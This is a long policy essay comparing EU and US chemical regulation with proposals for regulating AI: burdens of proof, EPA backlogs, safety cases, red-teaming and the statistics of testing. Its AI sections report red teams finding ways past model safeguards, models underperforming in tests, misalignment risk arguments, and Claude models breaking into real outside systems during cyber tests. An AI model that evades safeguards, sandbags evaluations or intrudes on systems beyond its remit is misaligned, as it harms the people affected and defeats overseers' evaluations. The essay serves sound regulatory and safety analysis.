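REACH lets a company leave out a test if it can justify doing so. It may argue that exposure is negligible, that the test is technically impossible, or that results for a similar substance can replace the test, which toxicologists call read-across. A company with no 90-day study of one solvent might point to a study of a closely related solvent and argue that the body breaks both down in the same way. The company has to show this, even if it is likely to be true. A file that only asserts the similarity will pass the completeness check but may fail a compliance check years later. Under REACH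 the seller makes these predictions, whereas EPA makes them itself for new chemicals.

The seller also commissions the tests and usually files only summaries of them. Belgium's scientific committee on REACH considers this arrangement highly prone to bias, according to *Towards a more effective REACH legislation in protecting human health*, by Godderis, De Ryck and colleagues. The paper cites an analysis of study summaries that found problems ranging from typing errors to omitted information that was relevant to the risk assessment.

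The best-known example that Godderis and colleagues give is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. A 2005 review found that no industry-funded study of low doses had reported significant effects, while more than 90 percent of government-funded studies had. This difference does not establish which side was right, and Godderis and colleagues accept that journals may prefer studies that find an effect. They want independent laboratories to do the testing, but they concede that few laboratories could meet the standards they have in mind, so the change might slow testing at first.

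Many files are also out of date. In 2019, 55 percent of audited companies had no system for keeping their registrations current, and 18 percent had missed an update that the law required. Companies sharing a registration do not always keep contributing to updates because they have little incentive to, according to Food Packaging Forum's summary of an ECHA report. ClientEarth says that companies update only about 10 percent of registrations each year. The safety report depends on a chemical's uses and tonnage, which can change even in years when a stable molecule needs no new toxicity study.

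Industry has a different explanation. *Simplifying REACH* (2025), a position paper from the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU), argues that tonnage is a poor guide to exposure. A factory may turn thousands of tonnes of a chemical into something else without exposing many people to it. Unless the company demonstrates "strictly controlled conditions", it must still provide the full set of tests. REACH allows waivers based on low exposure, but AmCham EU calls the conditions for them "unattainable in most cases". Companies therefore use many animals to produce data that, in its view, often make no difference to whether people can use the substance safely.

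REACH tells companies to test on vertebrates only as a last resort, so they have a legitimate reason to try read-across first, and an honest toxicologist may misjudge what ECHA will accept. ClientEarth also calls some of the law's terms, such as "brief description of use", far too vague to produce useful data. But unclear rules do not explain why more than half of the audited companies had no system for updating their files.

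### When leaving out a test pays

Suppose a missing study would cost €100,000 and ECHA checks one file in five. A company that does the study at the start pays €100,000. A company that leaves it out pays nothing unless ECHA checks the file, in which case it has to do the study after all. Its expected cost is €20,000. A fine removes the advantage only if

*q* × (*C* + *F*) ≥ *C*,

where *q* is the chance of a check, *C* is the cost of the study and *F* is the fine. The fine must therefore be at least (1 − *q*)/*q* times the cost of the study. With checks on 20 percent of files, that means four times the cost, or €400,000. With checks on 5 percent, it means nineteen times.

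This illustrative example ignores a company's reputation, exposure to lawsuits and sense of duty. But it shows why audits are a weak deterrent when the only consequence is an order to supply the missing study. ECHA cannot impose fines and must leave punishment to the member states.

Losing a registration would be a much stronger threat, because the company could no longer sell the chemical. ECHA made 206 decisions to invalidate or revoke registrations in 2025. But the purposes its annual report mentions are removing companies that no longer exist, applying EU sanctions, and dealing with firms that stop production after receiving a draft decision. The report does not present revocation as a routine response to poor safety data.

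Some sellers skip registration altogether. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a note for environment ministers, describes a project in which inspectors made 2,603 checks in 29 countries. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. Online sales make the rules harder to enforce because many parcels now go directly from foreign sellers to consumers.

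Omitted tests would be easier to deter in AI than in chemicals, because a regulator could audit every frontier model. Even a modest fine would then make it unprofitable to leave out a test. Delay would be a bigger problem, though. A toxicity study that arrives five years late still describes the chemical people are using, but developers replace models so quickly that AI audits would have to come before release or very soon after it.

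### The abandoned revision

ClientEarth and AmCham EU both want stronger enforcement, but they would change the rest of REACH in opposite directions. ClientEarth wants more tests for substances between 1 and 10 tonnes, a registration regime for polymers and a general duty to update files at least every two years. It would also require businesses to report how they use the most hazardous chemicals, and bar those that fail to report from applying for authorisation. AmCham EU wants more waivers where exposure is low. It would also end the automatic path from the candidate list towards authorisation, because applying can be prohibitively expensive for small firms and some of the substances pose little risk in practice.

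The Commission promised a revision of REACH in October 2020, partly to improve registration files, and then postponed it several times. It produced a draft in September 2025, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected it that month, according to National Law Review. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told a committee of the European Parliament that the Commission had suspended the reform. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that industry groups supported the decision and civil society groups opposed it. Campaigners had earlier counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society.

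The decision still stood in September, when *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) took it as its starting point. The Commission plans to simplify REACH through comitology, which lets it amend the technical annexes, including the list of tests, without a new law. But the rule that ECHA checks completeness before registration and quality afterwards is in the main text of the regulation, so it will stay unless the EU reopens the law.

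### What REACH achieved that TSCA did not

REACH ended the exemption for old chemicals. Companies had until May 2018 to register the last of them and had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations by then, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*. Many of the files have gaps, but ECHA knows who sells each registered substance and in roughly what amounts, and it publishes much of the hazard data.

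ECHA has also been able to demand missing data far more easily than EPA. In TSCA's first 29 years, EPA obtained tests on about 245 chemicals through rules and agreements. By the end of 2024, ECHA had issued more than 4,400 decisions covering over 2,900 chemicals. These figures somewhat overstate the gap, because ECHA's total includes decisions on tests that companies had proposed themselves. Still, a difference of more than ten to one is hard to explain without the change in who must provide the data.

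REACH did much less to speed up restrictions. To restrict a chemical, authorities must still establish an unacceptable risk, much as EPA must under TSCA. ClientEarth, citing the Commission's impact assessment, counts 28 restrictions between January 2011 and March 2022, or about 2.5 a year, when the EU had expected 11 a year. The pace has hardly changed since. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions since 2022 and six more in the final stages.

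The same could happen with AI. A law that required developers to file evaluations, but left the regulator to prove a model dangerous before restricting it, would probably produce much better information without making restrictions much faster. That information would still be valuable because customers, insurers and courts could also use it.

### Missing data and actual harm

A chemical can have a deficient file without harming anyone. In 2025 ECHA finished screening 119 substances that companies had newly registered above 100 tonnes, or moved into that range, in 2024. It found that 18 of them (15 percent) might need a restriction or an official hazard classification. It also completed three assessments that had been waiting for data from compliance checks, and concluded in all three that no further action was currently necessary.

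A file that passes every check may still miss a danger. REACH mostly assesses substances one at a time, but people absorb many at once. If four chemicals damage the liver in the same way and each has an exposure ratio of 0.3, each passes, but their combined ratio is 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. In 2026, a group of chemists proposed a "mixture allocation factor" to deal with this, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026). The factor would lower each substance's safe level to account for the other chemicals that people and wildlife already encounter. If regulators cut each safe level to a fifth of its current value, for example, a ratio of 0.3 would become 1.5 and the company would have to reduce exposure.

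Whether REACH has made people healthier is harder to establish. In an announcement reposted by Certifico (2026), ECHA says its work has helped lower emissions and the exposure of consumers and workers. Godderis and colleagues point to rising rates of diabetes, infertility and several other conditions, and argue that man-made products contribute substantially to them. But some of their most dramatic figures, such as the share of heart disease deaths due to pollution, cover all pollution, including dirty air, which REACH was not designed to control.

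Compliance checks examine documents, so they cannot settle this. Researchers would need to measure chemicals in people's blood, follow their health for years, and compare groups with different exposures. Godderis and colleagues note that REACH has no mechanism for such follow-up once a substance is on the market.

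## Review times, backlogs and costs

Under REACH, a company can usually sell a chemical before anyone has judged the quality of its safety file, but in the United States it has to wait for EPA's judgement if the chemical is new. Congress introduced this requirement in 2016, when it amended Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, but kept the 90-day deadline. Section 5 is therefore a useful case for studying the drawbacks of making companies wait.

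### From notice to decision

When a company files a premanufacture notice, EPA checks that it is complete before starting the 90-day review period. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) describes a review with 13 steps. Chemists establish what the substance is and whether it is already on the inventory. Other specialists estimate how long it would last in the environment and how it might affect fish and people, while engineers estimate how much would escape from the factory and how much would reach workers. EPA can use models where measurements are missing. It then compares the expected exposure with the hazard and discusses the result with the company.

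Before 2016, a company could start producing a new chemical if EPA did not respond, and the agency made a formal determination on only about 20 percent of submissions, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). Companies must now wait for a formal determination on every new chemical, even if EPA takes longer than 90 days.

Under the amended act, EPA can make five findings about a chemical. It can find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, that there is too little information for a reasoned evaluation, or that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk given the missing information. It can also find that companies will make the chemical in large amounts, leading to substantial exposure or release. Only the fifth finding, that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, lets production begin without an order.

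After any of the other four, EPA must issue an order, and it usually negotiates the terms with the company. If EPA's assessors think a chemical would harm fish, for instance, the case manager may ask whether the manufacturer can keep it out of rivers. An order can also require further tests, protective equipment or warning labels. Since the order binds only the company that signed it, EPA generally writes a separate rule requiring other companies to notify the agency before using the chemical in ways the order does not cover.

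### What EPA decided, and how quickly

The table uses GAO's figures for premanufacture notices. EPA finished 66 percent of reviews within 90 days in 2016, but the table leaves out that year because the new system had existed for only six months, so no review under it could yet have taken very long.

| Year | Reviews finished | Allowed without restrictions | Finished within 90 days | Took more than 180 days |
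|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 322 | 12% | 7% | 53% |
| 2018 | 207 | 27% | 3% | 89% |
| 2019 | 292 | 82% | 14% | 69% |
| 2020 | 237 | 55% | 8% | 70% |
| 2021 | 85 | 42% | 6% | 71% |
| 2022, to mid-May | 20 | 20% | 0% | 90% |

In May 2022, EPA was still reviewing 10 percent of the notices it had received from companies in 2018. EPA told GAO that it did not consider these deadlines missed, because its rules let a company voluntarily suspend the review period and almost every company with a late review had done so. But a company may have little choice, because EPA can restrict the chemical for lack of information if the company insists on an answer by day 90.

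Between June 2016 and May 2022, EPA finished 1,201 of these reviews and prohibited no chemicals. It allowed 44 percent without restrictions and 55 percent with them, and in 13 cases it required more information before production could start. But when microbes and new uses of existing chemicals are included, EPA finished about 1,390 reviews and companies withdrew 380 notices. Some of those companies presumably withdrew because they expected a bad result, so the absence of bans makes the system look more lenient than it was.

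The share of chemicals allowed without restrictions rose from 12 percent in 2017 to 82 percent in 2019, although Congress had not changed the legal test. The share has since fallen. By late June 2026, EPA had made only 13 "not likely" findings that year, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms. Duvall and colleagues report that in every other finding, EPA concluded that the substance "may present" an unreasonable risk. The chemicals under review differed from year to year, but a swing this large suggests that the officials who apply a burden of proof can matter as much as its wording.

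Opponents can also challenge an approval in court. In August 2026 two campaign groups sued EPA for approving two new chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

### How long is the queue?

The first backlog formed as soon as the amendments took effect, because they also applied to chemicals already under review. It shrank from 300 cases to fewer than 150 in the first half of 2017, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2017). EPA had 584 cases pending in January 2026 and 571 on 1 June.

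A standard formula gives the average wait in a queue whose length is fairly steady:

average wait = cases pending ÷ cases finished per unit of time.

EPA received 192 notices and 242 requests for exemptions in fiscal year 2024, or 434 cases in all. If cases arrived at the same rate in 2026, EPA was finishing roughly 465 a year, counting withdrawals, because the backlog fell by 13 in five months, or about 31 a year. Dividing the backlog of 571 cases by 465 gives an average wait of about 15 months.

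This estimate is rough. Exemption requests are supposed to take only 30 days, and if most of the pending cases are full notices, the wait for one could be up to two and a half years. But EPA told GAO that it had completed 32 risk assessments in November 2024 and 56 in December. If it kept up that average of 44 a month, the wait would be 13 months.

EPA would have to cut its backlog to about 107 cases to bring the average wait down to 90 days with 434 new cases a year. At the pace of early 2026, that would take nearly 15 years.

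A delay this long would reverse the result of the theory section's worked example about an AI developer. With a three-month review, pre-release proof was worth $130 million more than liability alone, but with a 15-month review it would be worth $350 million less. There are far fewer frontier models than new chemicals, but developers could still wait a long time if the regulator had only a handful of people able to test the models.

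### Why reviews take so long

EPA officials say that having to decide every case greatly increased their work. That was surely true at first, but companies now file far fewer notices. In fiscal years 2010 to 2015 they filed an average of about 640 a year, including those for microbes and new uses, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. If EPA made formal determinations on 20 percent of them, that was about 130 a year. In 2024 it had to make determinations on 192 notices, about 50 percent more. Each determination may take more work than before, but the number of determinations does not explain a backlog of 571.

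EPA's reviews of new industrial microbes also suggest that the legal test alone does not explain the delays. A company needs an affirmative finding to sell these microbes too, yet EPA finished between 62 and 97 percent of the reviews within 90 days in every year from 2016 to 2022. The comparison is imperfect because EPA handles microbes through a separate process and finished only 159 of these reviews in those years. But it shows that an agency can require proof before release and still meet a 90-day deadline in most cases.

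EPA also blames the notices for delays. Companies often send new information after the review has begun, such as a higher production volume, which can mean more pollution, or details about sites they do not control. EPA then has to redo its risk assessment, sometimes more than once, which can add months. It based this account on 94 cases from 2019 to 2022, all chosen because they had needed rework, so they can't show how common the problem is.

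Companies reply that EPA does not tell them clearly what to send. GAO interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 12 of them wanted clearer requirements. One said that Canada gives applicants a more complete list. The companies could have done more themselves, since 14 of the 19 had not asked for the optional meeting with EPA before filing, although several said they were experienced enough not to need one. EPA admitted in 2023 that it had not updated its procedural rules to match the 2016 amendments, partly because the people who would write the guidance were busy with the reviews. (It amended the rules in December 2024, and a challenge to them is before the Ninth Circuit.)

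The evidence for a staff shortage is strong. In June 2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors, who are essential to every review. The wider office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff that year and estimated it needed 374. It hired 26 people and lost 23. EPA's inspector general also traced gaps in the division's record-keeping and guidance to a lack of staff, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*.

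GAO puts more weight on management. It found in 2025 that the division did not follow seven of 13 recommended practices for running a federal programme, and in 2023 that EPA had not used a special authority to hire up to 25 scientists outside the normal civil service rules. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, describes this as siding with the manufacturers. EPA objected to the 2023 report, saying that GAO had overstated the role of planning and that Congress had never provided money to match the new duties. EPA's explanation seems more convincing, because GAO did not estimate how much faster a better-managed division would be, and EPA's appropriations for the programme stayed roughly level for six years after the amendments.

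Staff shortages matter more under the new default. Before 2016, an overworked agency let chemicals through without looking at them closely, which put the public at risk. Now a shortage holds chemicals back, at the companies' expense. One benefit is that the companies, which have lobbyists, now have a reason to complain about the shortage, although they can also ask Congress for a weaker test.

### Late reviews of existing chemicals

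Existing chemicals, unlike new ones, stay in use while EPA reviews them, so delay prolongs their use. The amendments give EPA three years to evaluate a chemical's risk, and it can extend this by six months. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it has one year to propose a rule and two years to finish it, and it can extend these deadlines under some conditions.

EPA finished nine of its first ten evaluations between two and seven months late, and fell much further behind on the rules. It completed its evaluation of the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020, so the final rule was due in August 2022. EPA had still not issued it by late June 2026.

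Some of this delay came from an attempt to avoid losing in court. In 2021 EPA began revising its first evaluations, and it told GAO that the changes might reduce later litigation. These changes included the assumption about protective equipment and the single finding for each chemical that the Fifth Circuit later rejected in the methylene chloride case.

Missed deadlines can also lead to lawsuits. Under a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, EPA had to complete eleven risk evaluations in 2026. By 29 June it had completed one and published drafts of only three of the other ten, which are due by 31 December. EPA has asked the court for extensions before. The pressure may affect quality. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*, reported that a watchdog group had criticised a new way of getting through the overdue evaluations, which was shown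 in an internal video.

### Fees

The amendments let EPA charge companies up to 25 percent of the cost of carrying out the act. The first fee rule, in 2018, brought in about 13 percent of estimated costs, and EPA itself called that estimate "artificially low".

EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law extended it, but only until 11 December, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). The manufacturers of a chemical under evaluation together owe about $4.3 million, half of it within 180 days after EPA publishes the final scope of the evaluation. In late June EPA had not published a final scope for any of the five chemicals it had chosen in December 2024, although all five scopes were overdue. Because of these delays, the first payments can't fall due before late December, and EPA will be unable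 to collect them unless Congress extends the authority again.

EPA has proposed cutting its staff for the act by about 61 full-time posts in fiscal year 2027. A law is likely to produce long waits, whatever standard of proof it sets, if companies must wait for an agency's decision and the agency's funding must be renewed every few months.

### What the rules cost, and who says so

Most of the evidence on cost comes from people with a stake in the answer. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical companies, surveyed its members. Its chief executive, Chris Jahn, told Congress that 70 percent of those surveyed had chosen to introduce products outside the United States because of problems with EPA's reviews, Manufacturing Dive reports. The association also uses a member survey in *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Stifling U.S. Innovation*, which argues that delays harm research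 spending and product launches. Its members knew which answers would help their case. The 70 percent is a share of companies, so a firm that launched one minor product in Europe first would count as much as one that moved its whole research programme there.

GAO has no such stake, and it picked its 19 manufacturers at random from groups of recent applicants. Sixteen reported delays, and ten said the review process had affected them financially. Six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones, which supports the long-standing complaint that strict rules for new products protect untested old ones. Only four mentioned harm to innovation. But 19 companies are too few to represent the industry, and GAO did not independently check everything they said.

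EPA's own counts are probably better evidence. The 192 notices in fiscal year 2024 were about 70 percent below the average for 2010 to 2015, but the loss of useful products could be much smaller, because companies had never made most of the chemicals they filed for. Between 1979 and June 2016 they filed 40,151 premanufacture notices and reported starting production in only 14,206 cases, or 35 percent. (That is about 380 new chemicals a year, roughly half the figure GAO gave in 2005.) When review is quick and cheap, a company can file for a chemical it may never sell, and it will stop doing so once review becomes slow.

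The decline may also have begun before the law changed. EPA counted only 189 premanufacture notices in the nearly nine months of fiscal year 2016 before the amendments, though it may have left out notices still under review when the amendments took effect.

*Change of tides in European chemical legislation* (Ujaczki and Backmann, 2025) reviews the evidence on whether REACH and related laws have damaged Europe's chemical industry. Both authors work for the drug company Roche, and their article, a viewpoint in *RSC Sustainability*, relies on earlier studies, including one by the industry's European trade association. They report that the EU industry's physical output has fallen and that it is losing world market share, even though its trade surplus has grown. They argue that regulation adds to the industry's costs, mainly because so many separate requirements accumulate. But they think expensive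 energy explains the plant closures since 2022 better than regulation does, and they also point to cheap American shale gas and Chinese state support.

That conclusion carries some weight because it comes from industry employees who would like simpler rules, but it is a judgement about several causes that acted at once. Energy prices jumped in 2022, whereas the cost of REACH built up over nearly two decades, and a gradual effect is harder to see in the data even if it is large.

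Estimates of the benefits have the opposite bias. Ujaczki and Backmann cite studies commissioned by ECHA and by BEUC, a European consumer organisation, which both concluded that the benefits significantly outweigh the costs. Particular companies bear the costs at once and record them in their accounts, while the benefits are spread over the whole population and may take decades to arrive, so any total depends on assumptions about how many illnesses the rules will prevent and what preventing each is worth. Ujaczki and Backmann add that these comparisons ignore the harm that slower economic growth could do to health care. That is reasonable, but the argument needs an estimate of how much REACH has slowed growth, which they do not offer.

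None of these studies isolates the effect of the burden of proof. The American complaints are mostly about slow and unpredictable reviews, which an agency could in principle fix without letting companies sell chemicals that nobody has assessed. In Europe, most companies do not have to wait for approval, so the costs of REACH are weak evidence of what waiting would add.

### The 2026 proposals

Republicans in Congress published two drafts to amend the act in early 2026. The House draft, released on 15 January, would revise many parts of it, while the Senate draft of 26 February is mostly about new chemicals, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Both would renew EPA's fees. By late June nobody had formally introduced either, and Democrats had given both drafts what Duvall and colleagues call "a chilly reception". Congress then postponed the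 amendments as the November elections approached, and Democrats won both chambers.

One proposed remedy is tiered review, in which EPA would sort new chemicals by likely risk and review the safer ones quickly. A manufacturer suggested much the same to GAO. EPA has already tried something similar for biofuels, where a dedicated team combines six risk assessments into one report. Grouping similar chemicals should save time without lowering the standard.

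A fast track requires EPA to sort chemicals before it has studied them, which is difficult because most notices have historically arrived without any test results. EPA already has a faster track for low-volume chemicals, and its record there is not very reassuring. Between 2018 and 2020, it refused 4 of 735 requests under that track and a smaller exemption for chemicals with low releases and exposures. In the first four and a half months of 2022, it refused 65 of 122. The mix of requests may have changed, but EPA was probably too lenient in the first period or too strict in the second. A fast track also needs staff, and in 2026 EPA was missing the 30-day limit for low-volume requests as well.

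Another remedy is to let outside assessors do some of the work. EPA already pays contractors to draft hazard and exposure reports and calculate risks, but its own officials set policy and write the rules. More contractors could relieve the shortage of toxicologists fairly quickly if EPA had the money to hire them. If applicants chose and paid the assessors instead, the arrangement would be closer to REACH, where the seller commissions the studies and the regulator often finds them inadequate. EPA would then need enough experts of its own to check the work.

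An environmental group told GAO that nobody should judge these reviews by their speed, since Congress wanted them to be thorough. But a year spent waiting for one of two health assessors doesn't make a review more thorough. The group also suggested that companies send complete information at the start, which would probably help more. EPA could refuse to start the review period until the information arrived, provided that it first published a clear list of what it needed.

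## What tests of AI models can prove before release

A regulator deciding what to require from AI developers will find test scores hard to interpret alone. If a model fails a virology test, it may be harmless, or the testers may have asked the questions badly. Safeguards that withstand twenty testers for a week may still fail within a month of public use. A safety case is meant to address this problem by making the developer explain why the results justify a particular release, so that a reader can dispute each step of the argument.

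### How a safety case fits together

The developer starts with a top claim about a specific deployment. For example, it might claim that offering a particular model to the public through its own servers, with certain safeguards, will not raise the expected harm from biological weapons above a fixed level. The developer then splits this into smaller claims, such as that the safeguards stop nearly all dangerous requests and that staff will notice if they begin to fail, and gives evidence for each. If one necessary claim is false, the top claim loses its support, however strong the evidence for the others.

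The developer also has to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each one on a standard form, and gives the example of a drone that is supposed to detect and avoid obstacles by combining signals from radar, cameras and other aircraft's transmitters. When radar clutter or a partly blocked view makes these signals disagree, the software can alternate between "avoid" and "ignore" and miss an obstacle. The form records where the fault lies, how engineers found it and what they can do about it. For an AI model, a defeater might be that the testers wrote all their requests in English, or that the model recognised the tests.

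Three papers adapted this method to advanced AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model could cause one but is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Affirmative safety*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, proposed putting the burden of proof on developers of high-risk AI, who would have to show that its risks stay below set limits. Marie Buhl and colleagues then described how companies and governments could use safety cases, and argued that each case needs objectives, arguments, evidence and a defined scope.

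### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a complete safety argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. In the example, tests have shown that without safeguards the assistant could meaningfully help someone trying to cause large-scale harm, so the developer has to argue that the safeguards offset this risk.

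It covers the risk from a novice who works alone, has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs screen its inputs and outputs. The developer also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report weaknesses and repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours.

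Experts first write a set of harmful requests covering the plausible routes to the harm. A red team then tries to get useful answers from the assistant with its safeguards in place, and the developer records how long each member takes. Testers who would have been banned keep working, with a penalty added to their recorded time, because actual bans would keep interrupting the test. The result is a curve that relates hours of effort to the number of harmful requests answered.

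The developer uses this curve to estimate the harm from novices in a year:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards stretch *p*(*t*) over a longer period, because a novice who needed 60 days to collect enough answers now needs 60 days plus the delay the red team measured. The developer subtracts the harm novices would do without the assistant from the result, and compares the remainder with a threshold.

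Suppose, for illustration, that 20 novices a year attempt an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. Each needs 60 answers from an AI assistant, one a day, and anyone who gets them all has a 5 percent chance of success. If 30 percent of novices will work for 60 days, the expected damage with an unprotected assistant is $3 billion a year. If safeguards add two days to each answer, the attempt takes 180 days. If only 5 percent of novices persist that long, the expected damage falls to $500 million. If the expected damage without the assistant would have been $200 million, the assistant adds $300 million, so it would pass if the threshold for added damage were $500 million.

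But if the safeguards really delay novices by only one day per answer, the attempt takes 120 days. If 12 percent of novices would persist that long, the assistant adds $1 billion, or twice the threshold. The conclusion therefore depends on the red team being at least as good at getting answers as the novices. In the example, the developer supports this assumption by hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them large sums for success and making sure that they own no shares in the company.

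Clymer and colleagues do not specify the threshold. A developer would have to turn the risk levels in its own safety policy, such as "high", into numbers. A public official would choose the threshold under the Red Book's approach.

The case has to remain true after release, when far more people can look for weaknesses and share what they find. The red team therefore keeps working, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading for the threshold. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards collapsed completely, because novices needed time to carry out their plans. Responding within a month would be fast enough in that case but far too slow for an attack that takes a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

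The response also works only if the developer hosts the model, so this argument could never justify publishing the weights.

Much of the support for the smaller claims is "expert assessment", including support for the claims that the requests are representative and that the risk estimate is cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the risk formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A regulator could easily mistake the final figure for a measurement, although the case does show which guesses produced it.

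Real safeguards have improved but can still be bypassed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that its red team needed several hours to find a general way past a newer model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. Every system it tested was still vulnerable, according to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A novice would presumably take longer than AISI's expert testers, but someone prepared to spend two weeks on an attack has many hours available, and may not need them if an expert has already shared a method. The developer would then depend heavily on noticing and fixing the weakness quickly.

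### When "the model can't do it" stops being true

It is much easier for a developer to argue that a weak model is safe. If skilled testers have done everything they can to get the model to help with a weapon and it still can't, the quality of its safeguards hardly matters. This applies in ordinary use and also if the model is stolen or openly released, though the developer has to leave a margin for capabilities that later training or better tools might add.

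For some of the main dangers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can no longer argue that its models are safe because they lack the ability to cause serious harm. When it launched one of its strongest models in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity "to cause serious damage". (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable.) For the next version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, so Anthropic could still use the argument for new weapons.

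It is hard to check whether a model close to the line for new weapons has crossed it. Version 5.2 followed in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used the model for a task involving viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the line, but complains that these decisions are "a function of vibes" because Anthropic did not make clear what score would have changed its mind. A regulator could require developers to name that score before they run the test.

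METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, another possible danger, but was uncertain. This too is an argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability, and it gets weaker as models get stronger. A model might also do worse in a test than it could elsewhere, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says researchers have observed in experiments.

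Once a model is capable enough, its developer must argue either that safeguards will contain it or that it is disposed to behave well. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses both arguments in a section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. One of the eight claims in the core argument is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and still unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment existed, other measures would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

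A regulator would want numbers for those words. If they mean a 2 percent chance of misalignment and a 60 percent chance of containing it, the chance of uncontained misalignment is up to 0.8 percent. If they mean 5 percent and 50 percent, it is up to 2.5 percent. Anthropic bases the first claim on more than test results, drawing on its assessment of the current models' alignment, the way it trained them, its experience with earlier models, and models it deliberately trained to go wrong.

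### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a model passes every one of *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For a large *n*, it is very close to

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean trials, the developer can rule out a failure rate above 3 in 10,000. That may sound reassuring, but a popular model might answer 300 million requests a day.

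| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at 300 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 900 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 9 |

Suppose a law treats one failure in a million uses as acceptable, and a model completes 10,000 trials without failing. Its true failure rate could still be above the legal limit, or it could be far lower, even zero. Neither the developer nor the state can prove its case, so the burden of proof decides the outcome. This hardly matters for harmless failures, such as rude replies, but for very rare and very serious failures, ordinary testing almost never settles the question.

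The formula also gives too low a limit for most real tests. If testers repeat 100 different requests 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends mainly on the request, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than to 10,000, and the limit rises from 0.03 percent to about 3 percent. If the program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the limit doubles.

A more basic problem is that the formula applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and testers do not choose those at random from everything that users will ask. They pick difficult or dangerous requests, which is sensible for finding faults, but the failure rate in the test may then be much higher than in ordinary use. It may also be lower, if users do something that no tester thought of.

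How rare a failure appears in tests depends heavily on which records are sampled. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real outside system, a rate of one in 47,000. After discovering a fourth in records that the search had missed, the company widened the search to 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That brought the rate to one in 120 million. The failures look about 2,500 times rarer in the second sample, mostly because the model had little opportunity to break into anything in so many of those records.

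Toxicologists have a similar difficulty when they test chemicals on rats. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the true rate could still be about 6 percent, so a study at realistic doses would probably miss a chemical that gives cancer to one person in 5,000. Laboratories therefore use much higher doses and estimate the risk at human doses from the results. If 20 percent of the rats develop tumours at 1,000 times the human dose, assuming that risk rises in proportion to dose gives an estimate of one case in 5,000 people. But if the body can cope with small amounts, the true number may be zero.

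Red teaming resembles the high doses used in toxicology tests, because expert attackers try to provoke failures that would otherwise be rare by putting a model under far more pressure than most users do. Toxicologists can measure a dose in milligrams and have some biological reasons for preferring one dose-response curve to another. But AI testers can't draw such a curve, because they have no agreed unit of pressure.

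### Forecasts compared with real use

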